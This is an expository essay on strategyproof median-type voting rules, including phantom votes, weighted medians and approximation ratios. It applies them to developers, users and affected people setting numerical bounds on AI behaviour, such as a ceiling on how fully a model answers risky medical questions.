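# Median-type voting rules for setting bounds on AI behaviour truthfully and without payments

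## Bounds on AI behaviour and why people might misreport them

Median voting lets a group choose a number. Each person states the number they want, an organiser sorts the numbers from lowest to highest, and the middle one becomes the decision. Economists have studied the method since the 1940s, largely because it gives people little reason to lie about what they want. Computer scientists later took it up as part of "mechanism design without money", the study of rules that have to work among self-interested people without payments.

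Such a group might want to set limits on AI systems. A behaviour bound, or bound, is a number that limits what a deployed AI system may do, such as a cap on its spending or a ceiling on a scale from 0 to 100. The company that trains a system, the people who use it and others affected by it may want quite different bounds. If they vote, each may overstate or understate what they want to move the result closer to it. How far can a median-type rule remove this incentive without payments, and what does the group lose in exchange?

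### Who sets the bounds today

Bounds on AI behaviour are mostly set by the companies that train the models, in documents they publish. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, covers the "bounds in which to operate" among much else, according to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026). The current version came out on 29 October 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within whatever room is left. By developers, OpenAI means the firms and people who build applications on its models.

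OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the company's rules into hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, and defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule bars the model from helping a user make a bomb, while a user who asks to be roasted can generally override the default against abuse. That post dates from March, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October text with its predecessor and finds the two similar in philosophy and practice.

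Some of the bounds in the new Spec are numerical. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the Spec's examples. In one, the model must propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour window before booking a business trip to London, and it may not go outside those limits even if doing so would serve the user. In the other, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. One user can set limits like these because the money at stake is their own. A limit on what a model tells everybody about dangerous drugs is harder to set, because people who never use the system may care a good deal about what it tells others.

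Those people have no vote at present. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users to settle conflicts between them. The model is also meant to consider the circumstances of people its work affects, but they issue no instructions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and a broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI also collects outside opinion, for example by surveying more than 1,000 people for *Collective alignment* (2025). Its rival Anthropic also guides its models with a written document, called a constitution, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

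OpenAI reports that its contributors often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely, which suggests that a vote may be unnecessary. But those contributors work for one company, and a developer and a stranger who fears the developer's product have less reason to agree. OpenAI also concedes in the same post that models often operate where no single answer is morally correct and acceptable to everyone.

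### A ceiling for seven people

Suppose a scale measures how fully a model answers risky medical questions, from 0 (it refuses them all) to 100 (it answers them all in full detail). Seven parties must choose one ceiling that the model may not exceed. Two are developers, the company that trained the model and a firm that builds a health application on it, and they want ceilings of 70 and 80. Three are users, who want 50, 60 and 90. The last two are affected people, who don't use the model but fear what its answers to others might lead to, and they want 10 and 20.

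The scale is a simplification. The February 2025 Model Spec, which the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses, had a rule in words that the model should give information without giving regulated advice. To vote on a number, the seven would first need example answers for each part of the scale, so that 60 means the same thing to all of them.

A participant's *peak* is the bound they like best. Their *report* is the bound they state, which may differ from their peak. Preferences are *single-peaked* if, between any two outcomes on the same side of the peak, the person prefers the one closer to it. The user whose peak is 60 then prefers 70 to 80, and 50 to 40. The definition does not restrict how that user compares 50 with 80, so people may mind a ceiling that is too high far more than one that is too low. Much of the literature makes a narrower assumption. *Mechanism Design for Facility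 Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys a basic model in which each person's loss grows at a fixed rate with the distance between the outcome and their peak. The facility might be a library on a street, but the same mathematics applies to choosing a classroom's temperature or a ceiling on AI behaviour.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible here but not certain. Someone might think partial answers are the most dangerous, because they give a reader enough information to act but not enough to act safely. That person could rank a ceiling of 0 first, 100 second and 50 last, which is not single-peaked.

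### Gaming the mean

Averaging is the obvious way to combine the seven reports, but it can reward misreporting. The seven peaks add up to 380, so the mean is 54.3 if everyone reports truthfully. If the developer whose peak is 80 reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 57.1, which is closer to what the developer wants. The developer only has to guess that the mean will be below 80.

Everyone else has a profitable misreport as well. The table gives the best one for each participant when the other six tell the truth.

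| Participant | Peak | Best report under the mean | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | 10 | 0 | 52.9 |
| Affected person | 20 | 0 | 51.4 |
| User | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| User | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Developer | 70 | 100 | 58.6 |
| Developer | 80 | 100 | 57.1 |
| User | 90 | 100 | 55.7 |

The two users in the middle get exactly the ceiling they want. Users whose preferred ceilings are near the ends of the scale have little room to exaggerate.

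If all seven people game the rule, the process can settle at only one bound, 57.1. The four people with peaks of 60 and above report 100, the other three report 0, and nobody can do better by changing only their own report. This bound is close to the honest 54.3, but the organiser learns only which direction each person wants the bound to move. The result also depends on who knows how to game the rule. If only the two developers exaggerate, the bound is 61.4. If only the two affected people do, it is 50.

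Another natural rule takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest reports, which is 50 here. Chan and colleagues point out that this rule has the same defect, because the person at the low end gains by reporting a lower number. The affected person whose peak is 10 can report 0 and bring the ceiling down to 45.

The median of the seven peaks is 60. The developer's move from 80 to 100 doesn't change it, because 80 was already above the median.

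### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Where losses are distances, the condition fits on one line. Take a participant with peak p, write R for everybody else's reports, and write f for the rule that turns reports into a bound. Then for every possible R and every alternative report r,

|f(p, R) − p| ≤ |f(r, R) − p|.

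The left side is the participant's loss from telling the truth, and the right side is the loss from reporting r. A rule fails the test if lying reduces a participant's loss in even one case, so the mean fails. The test is strict because telling the truth must be at least as good as lying even for someone who knows exactly what everyone else will report.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that very few voting rules are strategyproof. Suppose a rule always picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order. Then the rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter's favourite among those options always wins. With only two options, a simple majority vote is strategyproof. A company that fixes a hard rule alone is a dictator in this technical sense, and the arrangement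 is strategyproof because nobody else's report counts.

When voters may hold any ranking, majority preferences can form a cycle, and the Borda count can reward voters for misreporting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, makes C the winner with 25 points against 24 for B. If one of the nine voters who rank B, C, A instead reports B, A, C, C loses a point and ties with B, that voter's true favourite. If a second voter does the same, B wins outright.

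Suppose A, B and C are three ceilings on a scale. Voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle ceiling last, because it is always closer to their peak than one of the outer two. But in this group, eleven voters rank A last, eight rank B last and four rank C last, so some voters' preferences are not single-peaked whichever ceiling is in the middle. Single-peakedness therefore excludes groups like this one, and with them circular majorities. When an odd number of people have single-peaked preferences, some option always beats every other in a head-to-head vote.

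Only about 10^30 of the roughly 10^160 ways to rank the 101 whole-number ceilings from 0 to 100 are single-peaked. A strategyproof rule must give no one with an allowed ranking a reason to lie, so allowing only single-peaked rankings removes most of the cases that could make a rule fail this test. Some rules that are not dictatorships, including the median, are then strategyproof. Hervé Moulin later identified all the strategyproof rules for this setting, including some with phantom votes, which are fixed reports that the designer adds to the real ones.

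The escape depends on an assumption about people's preferences that can't be checked from a voting form. If one of the seven people liked half-answers least, the median might give that person a reason to misreport. The other six would still have no reason to, because whether honesty is in their interest depends only on their own preferences.

### Why leave money out

Payments offer another way around the theorem. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each participant states how much money every possible bound is worth to them. The rule picks the bound with the highest total stated value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. Under the usual assumptions about how people value money, each participant then does best by reporting honestly.

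Suppose the mechanism is applied to the seven, and six of them lose $1 for every point between the bound and their peak. The developer, whose peak is 80, loses $1,000 a point because its revenue depends on the bound. The mechanism picks 80, and the other six lose $200 in total. Without the developer, it would have picked a bound from 50 to 60, and they would have lost $140. The developer gets its preferred ceiling and pays the $60 difference.

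No one has lied, and the outcome is efficient if dollars measure what matters. But they measure it badly when wealth is unequal, because an affected person with little money cannot offer much to avoid even a severe injury, while a company can offer a great deal to protect a product. Payments also create a legitimacy problem, because people who might accept losing a vote on a safety limit may well refuse to accept a limit that somebody bought.

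In practice, an organiser would also have to find the affected people, bill those whose reports changed the outcome, and get each person to put a price on many possible ceilings. The six cannot share the developer's $60 as compensation either. The payment grows with the losses they state, so sharing it would give them a reason to overstate those losses.

Payments let people express how strongly they feel, which they can't do by reporting a single number. The affected person for whom a ceiling of 60 means real danger gets only one report, as does a user who barely minds either way. Some researchers who study training AI on people's comparisons claim that truthful input there requires payments.

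### Lies about facts

Strategyproofness deals with lies about preferences, such as the developer reporting 100 when it wants 80, but not with lies about facts. Suppose the developer truthfully reports 80 but tells the others that the model gets one drug dose in a thousand wrong, when the developer's own tests show one in fifty. The users with peaks of 50 and 60 believe this and now sincerely want 70 and 75. All seven then report their true peaks, and the median rule sets the ceiling at 70 instead of 60.

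A voting rule cannot prevent that deception, because it happened before anyone voted, but outside tests of the model might. A group can also vote on a factual question, such as how often the model errs, and Conitzer and colleagues point to a literature on "epistemic democracy" about doing so. Such a vote can get the answer wrong, whereas the seven peaks have no correct answer of that kind.

People also misstate their preferences unintentionally. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, warns that people who compare a model's outputs for training may answer strategically if they think it will benefit them, but also that they tire over long sessions and that their answers shift with mood and framing. A strategyproof rule removes the incentive to answer strategically, but it doesn't correct for fatigue, mood or framing.

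## Proofs for one bound: the median and its relatives

The developer whose peak is 80 gains nothing by reporting 100 under the median rule. To prove the rule strategyproof, one has to show that no participant can ever gain by lying, whatever the others report.

### Why no lie pays

The affected person whose peak is 10 faces six other reports of 20, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The ceiling is the median of the seven reports, which is the fourth lowest. Any report from 0 to 60 therefore leaves the ceiling at 60. A report between 60 and 70 becomes the ceiling, and any report above 70 makes the ceiling 70. This person can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Since they want 10, they can't do better than 60, which they already get by truthfully reporting 10.

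The argument works for anyone. Set one participant aside and sort the other six reports. Call the third lowest L and the fourth lowest U. If the participant reports r, the outcome is

med(r, L, U),

which is r itself if r lies between L and U, and otherwise whichever of L and U is nearer. The participant's own report has no effect on L or U. In effect, the other six offer a menu of ceilings from L to U, and the rule hands over the item closest to the report.

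An honest participant whose peak is on the menu gets that peak. One whose peak is below L gets L, and prefers it to everything else on the menu because their preferences are single-peaked and every other option is further above their peak. Similarly, one whose peak is above U gets U, the option they like best on the menu. Among the seven, the menu runs from 60 to 70 for the three people with peaks below 60, from 50 to 60 for the three with peaks above 60, and from 50 to 70 for the user at 60.

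The proof holds however fast a person's loss grows with distance from their preferred bound. Someone who minds a ceiling that is too high ten times as much as one that is too low still has no reason to lie.

More generally, a rule is strategyproof exactly when each participant faces a menu that their own report can't change and receives the best item on it according to that report. Economists call a version of this the taxation principle. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, traces the same idea to a Soviet school of control theory, which called it the fair play principle.

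Strategyproofness guarantees only that the truth is never worse than a lie. Suppose all seven people report 30, though none of them wants 30. The ceiling is then 30, and no one can move it alone, so nobody has a reason to change their report. Novikov points out that median rules can have dishonest equilibria of this kind. None of the seven would have done worse by reporting honestly, but people have to realise this, and whether they do is a question for experiments.

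### Coalitions

People might also coordinate their lies. Chan and colleagues call a rule *group strategyproof* if no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting, and the median meets this condition too.

Suppose a coalition wants to raise the ceiling above 60. Everyone who gains from that has a peak above 60, so the coalition can include only the people at 70, 80 and 90. The other four of the seven people still report 60 or less, so the median can't exceed 60 whatever the coalition reports. A coalition that wants a lower ceiling can include only the people at 10, 20 and 50, and it fails for the same reason.

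The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) credits Moulin with the more general result that every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked.

This protection ends if participants can pay each other. The developer at 80 could pay the user at 60 to report 70, which would raise the ceiling to 70. The user accepts a ceiling 10 points above their preferred level in exchange for the money. Leaving payments out of the voting rule doesn't stop participants from paying each other privately, and one bribe is enough if it goes to the person whose report sets the ceiling. Secret reports help because they make that person harder to identify.

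### The median as the majority's choice

The median also beats every other bound in a head-to-head vote. The four people with peaks of 10, 20, 50 and 60 all prefer 60 to any higher ceiling, and the four with peaks of 60, 70, 80 and 90 all prefer it to any lower one. The economist Duncan Black observed this in the 1940s.

With an even number of people there are two middle reports, and no bound between them loses a majority vote to any other. Taking their midpoint is not strategyproof. If the user at 90 drops out, for example, the two middle reports are 50 and 60, and their midpoint is 55. The user at 60 can then report 70, which moves the midpoint to 60. The organiser can avoid this by deciding beforehand always to take the lower of the two, or always the higher.

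In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) use majority votes, rather than truthfulness, to argue for the median. An organiser who collects only peaks doesn't know how people rank the other bounds. Nakada and Yoshimura consider rules that may select several bounds, and they call such a rule *peak-robust* if, for all single-peaked preferences that fit the reported peaks, no selected bound would lose a majority vote to an unselected one.

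Suppose a peak-robust rule selected 50 for the seven people. The four with peaks from 60 to 90 might all prefer 100 to 50, so the rule would have to select 100 as well. But all seven prefer 90 to 100, so selecting 100 would be wasteful. Similar reasoning rules out every ceiling except 60.

The reasoning fails if some people want 0 and others want 100, because neither extreme is then wasteful. Nakada and Yoshimura cover this case by adding *tail invariance*, which requires that the result stay the same when the most extreme peaks change but the middle does not. They prove that, for an odd number of voters, the median is the only efficient rule that meets both conditions.

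A weaker form of peak-robustness, together with several other conditions, allows quantile rules. These select every bound between two order statistics, for example every bound from 50 to 70.

Their theorem supports using the median even in a group whose members would never lie. But it assumes that a bare majority should prevail. Someone who thinks loosening a safety limit should take more than four votes out of seven will reject peak-robustness and want a different strategyproof rule.

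### Moulin's theorem

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out what those rules are. He considered rules with four properties:

- The rule uses only the participants' reported peaks.
- It is *anonymous*: swapping two people's reports never changes the outcome.
- It is *efficient*: it never picks a bound if another would suit someone better and nobody worse. On a scale, this means that the outcome always lies between the lowest and highest peaks.
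- It is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences.

His theorem is that a rule for n people has all four properties if and only if there are n − 1 fixed numbers α₁, …, αₙ₋₁ on the scale such that, for all peaks p₁, …, pₙ,

f(p₁, …, pₙ) = med(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁).

The fixed numbers are called phantom votes. With seven voters, the rule uses six phantoms, and the outcome is the seventh lowest of the thirteen numbers. If three phantoms are at 0 and three are at 100, they cancel out, and the outcome is the ordinary median of the seven real votes.

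One half of the theorem is easy to prove. A phantom acts like a participant whose report never changes, so each real participant still faces a menu that their own report can't alter. The argument for the ordinary median therefore applies unchanged.

The converse, that no other rule has the four properties, is harder to prove. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain it by moving reports to the ends of the scale. Suppose that, under any rule with the four properties, one participant reports 40 and the outcome is 50. If that participant reported 0 instead, the outcome would still be 50. To see why, suppose the outcome changed to some other number y.

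- If y is above 50, consider a person whose true peak is 0. Honesty gives them y, while reporting 40 gives them 50, which they prefer. The rule would reward their lie.
- If y is below 50, consider a person whose true peak is 40. If y is between 40 and 50, reporting 0 clearly helps them. If y is, say, 5, it helps them only if they prefer 5 to 50. But some people with a peak of 40 do, because they mind high ceilings far more than low ones. The rule sees only peaks and can't tell these people apart from anyone else at 40, so it would reward their lie.

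Both cases contradict strategyproofness, so y must be 50. Similarly, anyone who reports a number above the outcome could report 100 instead without changing the outcome.

The outcome therefore does not change if every report below it moves to 0 and every report above it moves to 100. Since the rule is anonymous, the outcome now depends only on how many people report 100. Let αₖ be the outcome when k people report 100 and the rest report 0. By efficiency, α₀ = 0 and α₇ = 100, because everyone agrees in those two cases. The other six values, α₁ to α₆, are the phantoms. They never decrease as k rises, because otherwise someone with a peak of 100 would do better by reporting 0.

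We still have to check that the outcome is the median of the thirteen numbers. Suppose that the outcome isn't anyone's report, and that k people report something higher. Then it equals αₖ. The other 7 − k reports are below it and k − 1 phantoms are at or below it, which makes six numbers. The k higher reports are above it and 6 − k phantoms are at or above it, which also makes six, so the outcome is the median. When the outcome is one of the reports, a similar count shows that it is the median.

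Moulin's first condition, that the rule uses only the voters' peaks, is unnecessary. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, shows that any efficient, strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences already satisfies it. He also shows that the theorem holds on any set of at least two points on a line, such as a scale of whole numbers or a short list of candidate ceilings.

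If the rule need not be efficient but still uses only peaks, α₀ and α₇ no longer have to be 0 and 100. There are then n + 1 phantoms, or eight for seven people, and the outcome is the eighth lowest of fifteen numbers. An organiser can use the two extra phantoms to limit the possible outcomes. With four phantoms at 0 and four at 40, for example, the outcome is the ordinary median or 40, whichever is lower. A regulator's cap on what a company and its users may choose has the same effect. The seven people would get 40 even if all of them wanted 90, so the rule is inefficient. With all eight phantoms at 40, the outcome is 40 however people vote.

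Some strategyproof rules that aren't efficient use more information than people's peaks. For example, a majority vote between ceilings of 30 and 70 is strategyproof, but a person with a peak of 45 could prefer either one, so the organiser has to ask which.

### What the phantoms decide

Moulin concluded that when people have single-peaked preferences on a line, "it makes little sense to object" to the median or its variants. But the variants can give very different results. If all six phantoms are at the same number, anywhere from 10 to 90, that number becomes the ceiling for the seven people. Moulin's theorem therefore hardly restricts which ceiling this group gets, although it does restrict how a rule may respond to reports.

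The table shows several choices of phantoms. The last column gives the number of people who must report c or more for the ceiling to reach c.

| Six phantom votes | Resulting rule | Ceiling for the seven | People needed to reach c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | Lowest report | 10 | 7 |
| Four at 0, two at 100 | Third-lowest report | 50 | 5 |
| Three at 0, three at 100 | Median | 60 | 4 |
| Two at 0, four at 100 | Fifth-lowest report | 70 | 3 |
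| All at 100 | Highest report | 90 | 1 |
| Evenly spaced | Depends on the level | 57.1 | c% of the group, rounded up |
| Three at 0, three at 50 | Median up to 50, then lowest report | 50 | 4 up to 50, 7 above it |

The first five are order-statistic rules, which select the k-th lowest report for a fixed k. Moving phantoms towards 0 makes these rules more cautious. With all six at 0, the sorted list begins with six zeros and the seventh number is 10. The ceiling can then rise only if everyone agrees. This is a strong safeguard against a harmful ceiling, but a single participant who reports 0 can switch off all risky medical answers for everybody. With four phantoms at 0 and two at 100, the list starts 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 20, 50, so the ceiling is 50. Five people must agree to raise the ceiling, so any three can block it.

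Six evenly spaced phantoms, at 14.3, 28.6, 42.9, 57.1, 71.4 and 85.7, divide the scale into seven equal parts. Three of the reports (10, 20 and 50) and three of the phantoms lie below 57.1, so 57.1 is the seventh-lowest number. Under this rule a higher ceiling needs wider agreement: three people can secure a ceiling of at least 30, but a ceiling of at least 80 takes six. At the bottom of the scale, however, the rule is less cautious than the median. If six people report 0 and one reports 100, the median is 0, but the evenly spaced phantoms give 14.3.

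Jennings and colleagues describe all these rules with a *grading curve*, a function g that gives the share of the group needed to reach each level y. The outcome is the highest y for which at least a share g(y) of the group reports y or more. For evenly spaced phantoms on a scale from 0 to 100, the curve is the straight line g(y) = y/100.

A curve is often easier to discuss than a list of phantoms, because a group can directly debate how much agreement a ceiling of 80 should need. A curve also works for any number of participants, whereas a list of phantoms has to change whenever somebody joins. If groups of every size use the same curve, two groups that separately choose a ceiling of 50 will also choose 50 when they vote together.

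On an artificial scale, the result from evenly spaced phantoms can depend on how the answers are numbered. Suppose the organiser had renumbered the example answers so that each old number x became x²/100. The seven peaks are now 1, 4, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81. Their median is 36, which is the old 60 and stands for the same answers as before. But phantoms evenly spaced on the new scale give 42.9, or 65.5 on the old one, so the renumbering loosens the ceiling even though nobody has changed their mind.

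Jennings and colleagues prove that, on a continuous scale, the only anonymous, strategyproof rules that avoid this problem are the order-statistic rules and rules that ignore the reports. Even spacing has a clear meaning for a spending cap in dollars, but an order-statistic rule is safer for a scale of medical answers.

Whoever chooses the phantoms has a good deal of power over the result. A company could place all six at 70, its own preferred ceiling, and invite the other participants to vote. The ceiling would then stay at 70 unless all seven reports fell on the same side of it, even though the rule would be anonymous, efficient and strategyproof. The organiser must also place the phantoms before seeing the reports, because otherwise participants would have a reason to misreport to influence the placement.

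### Active expertise

The evenly spaced phantoms give 57.1, the same result as the mean if all seven people game it. V. N. Burkov and his colleagues, a Soviet research school at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, reached this connection from the opposite direction. Since 1969 they had studied organisations whose members have their own goals, under the name "theory of active systems". One of their problems, *active expertise*, concerned a panel of experts who each want a particular result and can distort their estimates to get it.

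According to Novikov, the school began with a rule that people can manipulate, such as the mean, and worked out the result that manipulation would eventually produce. It then built a rule that gives the same result when people report their true peaks. The calculation for the mean and the seven people follows.

1. Sort the peaks: 10, 20, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90.
2. Work out the mean if nobody reports 0 and everyone reports 100, then if one person reports 0 and the rest report 100, and so on up to six people at 0. This gives 100, 85.7, 71.4, 57.1, 42.9, 28.6 and 14.3.
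3. Pair the two lists in order and keep the smaller number of each pair: 10, 20, 50, 57.1, 42.9, 28.6, 14.3.
4. Take the largest of these, which is 57.1.

Burkov's school proved that the new rule is strategyproof. Its phantoms are the numbers from step 2, apart from the 100. The school called a participant who gets exactly what they want a "dictator". If the user at 60 wanted 55 instead, the ceiling would be 55, and that user would be a dictator on the interval from 42.9 to 57.1.

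An organisation that already averages reports has a reason to switch to evenly spaced phantoms. They produce the same bound as the mean does when everyone games it perfectly, and with them honest participants lose nothing to people who are better at gaming.

Researchers in the two traditions had little contact and at first did not cite each other. Novikov is a successor to the Soviet school, but he acknowledges that the Western result on this problem came out first.

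### Treating the three groups differently

Anonymous rules treat developers, users and affected people alike. A group may want to treat them differently, for instance because affected people bear risks without getting anything in return.

A simple way to give some people more weight is to count their reports more than once. If each of the two affected people counts twice, the list becomes 10, 10, 20, 20, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, and the median falls from 60 to 50. If each counts three times, they hold six of the eleven votes, and the median falls to 20. Small changes in weight can therefore move the median a lot when the reports lie far apart.

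A weighted median is strategyproof as long as the organiser fixes the weights in advance. Changing a report moves all its copies together, so the menu of outcomes each participant can reach still depends only on the others' reports. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) uses such a rule for four participants, one of whom the organiser names beforehand and counts twice.

Weights that depend on the reports can reward misreporting. Suppose an organiser wants to give strong feelings more influence, and counts a report three times if it is 25 or less or 75 or more. With honest reports the ceiling is still 60. But the developer whose peak is 70 can report 75, which triples its weight and moves the ceiling to 75. The ceiling is then 5 points from its peak instead of 10. Letting people state how strongly they feel and weighting them accordingly has the same problem, because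 anyone unhappy with the result could claim the maximum.

Group membership can raise the same problem. If affected people's votes count double and anyone can register as affected, people can lie to double their vote, so the organiser needs some way to check who is affected.

Vetoes give the designer finer control than weights. Jennings and colleagues restate an older result that describes strategyproof rules through *winning coalitions*. For each level c, the designer lists the sets of people who can together raise the ceiling to at least c. A person who reports 50 counts as a yes for every level up to 50 and a no for every level above it. The rule is strategyproof if the designer fixes the lists beforehand, adding people to a winning coalition never makes it lose, and a coalition that can secure one level can also secure every lower level.

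Suppose any four of the seven people can raise the ceiling as far as 40, but to raise it further, the four must include at least one affected person. The ceiling would then be 40, because five people want more than that but neither affected person does. Nobody can gain by lying, and the affected people have a veto only above 40, where the risk is greatest.

Another rule gives the three groups equal weight whatever their size. It takes the median within each group, then the median of those three results. If a group has an even number of reports, the rule uses the lower of the two middle ones. The developers' median is 70, the users' is 60 and the affected people's is 10, so the ceiling is 60. The rule is strategyproof because it amounts to a fixed list of winning coalitions, in which two of the three groups must agree.

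The group rule also guards against packing the vote, which strategyproofness doesn't prevent. If the developers bring in two allies who report 100, the plain median of all nine reports rises to 70. Under the group rule, the developers' figure rises to 80 but the ceiling stays at 60.

Dropping anonymity makes the rules harder to specify. Weymark shows that a strategyproof rule that uses only peaks then needs one number for every possible set of participants, namely the outcome when the people in that set report the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. For seven people that is 128 numbers, and efficiency fixes two of them, whereas the anonymous case needs six phantoms. Some choices of these numbers make one person a dictator. Strategyproofness doesn't rule this out, so the fairness of a rule needs a separate defence.

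### When preferences have another shape

Moulin's theorem covers rules that work for every single-peaked preference. If an organiser knows more about what people want, other rules become possible. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) studies people who care only about distance from their preferred bound, so that a ceiling 10 points too high is as bad as one 10 points too low. It finds that the strategyproof rules then include medians with phantoms and additional rules that have jumps.

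For example, suppose engineers can't enforce a ceiling between 40 and 60. The rule might take the median and, if it falls in the gap, move it to the nearer edge. Someone with a peak of 45 would then get 40 if theirs is the median report. If their preferences are symmetric, meaning they care only about distance from their peak, they have no reason to lie, because any other ceiling they could bring about is further from 45. But if they mind a ceiling that is too strict more than one that is too loose, they may prefer 60, and they can get it by reporting 60. People may well find one kind of error much worse than the other when setting a ceiling on dangerous answers, so it is risky to assume that their preferences are symmetric.

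Under the median rule, people can gain by misreporting once more kinds of preference are allowed. Suppose the affected person whose peak is 10 thinks half-answers are the most dangerous. They still like 10 best, but they like ceilings less and less up to 60, the worst of all. Above 60 they like them more again, because fuller answers come with fuller warnings. If this person honestly reports 10, the ceiling is 60. Their menu runs from 60 to 70, so they can report 70 and get 70, which they prefer.

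The lie hurts the other affected person, who wanted 20 and might have expected an ally. The median also loses its majority, because four people now prefer 70 to 60: the double-peaked person and those with peaks of 70, 80 and 90.

Such preferences do harm only when the dip falls within a person's menu. If the group had set the bound at the lowest report, the same person's menu would run from 0 to 20, and they would honestly choose 10. Asking everyone for a full ranking instead of a peak would not help, because the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again once any ranking is allowed.

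In a large group the two middle reports usually lie close together, so one double-peaked voter can move the ceiling only slightly. But many voters who share a fear of half-answers could move it a long way, because each would have a reason to tell the same lie.

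## Worst-case analysis: what truthfulness costs on one bound

A strategyproof rule can still give a poor result, for example if it always sets the ceiling at 40 regardless of the votes. To compare truthful rules, we need to measure how well a bound serves the group, and how far a rule's bound can fall short of the one an organiser would choose if they knew everyone's peak.

*Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) proposed accepting a somewhat worse bound in exchange for truthful reports, and calculated how much worse it can be. Economists had mostly judged voting rules by yes-or-no properties such as efficiency. Computer scientists often accept a solution provably close to the best one, usually because the best one takes too long to compute. Here the best bound is easy to compute, but a rule that always picks it may reward lying.

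They use two measures of cost. The *social cost* of a bound is the total of everyone's distances from it, and the *maximum cost* is the distance of the person furthest away. For either measure, the *approximation ratio* of a rule f is the largest value, over all possible peaks, of

cost of the bound that f picks ÷ lowest cost of any bound.

A rule with a ratio of 1 always picks the best bound, while one with a ratio of 2 can pick a bound up to twice as bad as the best one. These ratios assume that a point of distance is equally bad for everyone and in both directions, and they may change if it isn't.

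### Total distance

The median has a ratio of 1 for total distance. The seven people's median is 60, and their distances from it are 50, 40, 10, 0, 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 160. Raising the ceiling by a point moves it away from the four people with peaks of 60 or less and towards only three, so the total rises. Lowering it by a point also raises the total, because it moves away from the four people with peaks of 60 or more. Alon, Feldman and colleagues (2009), in *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks*, make the general argument that any move away from the median takes the bound further from at least half the group.

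Even if everybody is honest, the mean does worse, with a ceiling of 54.3 and a total distance of 165.7. The gap can be much larger. If six people want 0 and one wants 100, the total distance is 171.4 at the mean and 100 at the median. So by this measure, requiring a truthful rule doesn't make the group worse off.

### The worst-off person

The total distance doesn't show who bears the loss. If four people want 100 and three want 0, the median is 100, and the three who want 0 bear the entire loss of 300 points. An organiser may prefer to keep the greatest distance for any one person small. Alon and colleagues suggest that a town would minimise the total distance when placing a library, and the greatest distance when placing a fire station.

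The best bound for the worst-off person is the midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks, but people can gain by lying about their peaks if the midpoint is used. For the seven, the midpoint is 50, which is at most 40 points from anyone's peak. The median is 60, which is 50 points from the affected person who wants 10, or 1.25 times the 40 points.

The median's worst-case ratio for the greatest distance is 2. Any bound between the lowest and highest peaks is at most the full range away from anyone, and the best choice, the midpoint, is still half the range away from somebody. The group with four people at 100 and three at 0 reaches this limit, because the median's greatest distance is 100 and the midpoint's is 50. The ratio is also at most 2 for the lowest report, the highest report and a dictatorship, which also always give a bound within that range.

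Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof rule can have a ratio below 2 unless it uses chance, so no such rule can beat a dictatorship's ratio without chance.

1. Two people have peaks of 0 and 100. Either end would give a ratio of 2, so the rule must pick something strictly between them, say 55.
2. Now suppose the peaks are 0 and 55. For the same reason, the rule must pick something strictly between 0 and 55.
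3. The person at 55 can then report 100, which takes us back to the first case, and get exactly 55. The rule has rewarded a lie.

The argument works whatever number the rule picks in the first step. It extends to larger groups if the extra people all have peaks of 50.

Payments would remove this factor-of-2 loss, at least if everyone values a point at the same known amount. Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that the midpoint becomes truthful if each participant pays for the distance by which their report moves it. The user at 90 moves the midpoint from 45 to 50 and pays for 5 points. Reporting 100 would bring it another 5 points closer, but they would also pay for another 5, so they would gain nothing by exaggerating.

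### Leaving the result partly to chance

A lottery can lower the factor to 3/2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's *left-right-middle rule* picks the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and their midpoint with probability 1/2. The seven people would get a ceiling of 10, 90 or 50. The greatest distance is 80 in the first two cases and 40 in the third, so its expected value is 60, which is 1.5 times the best possible 40.

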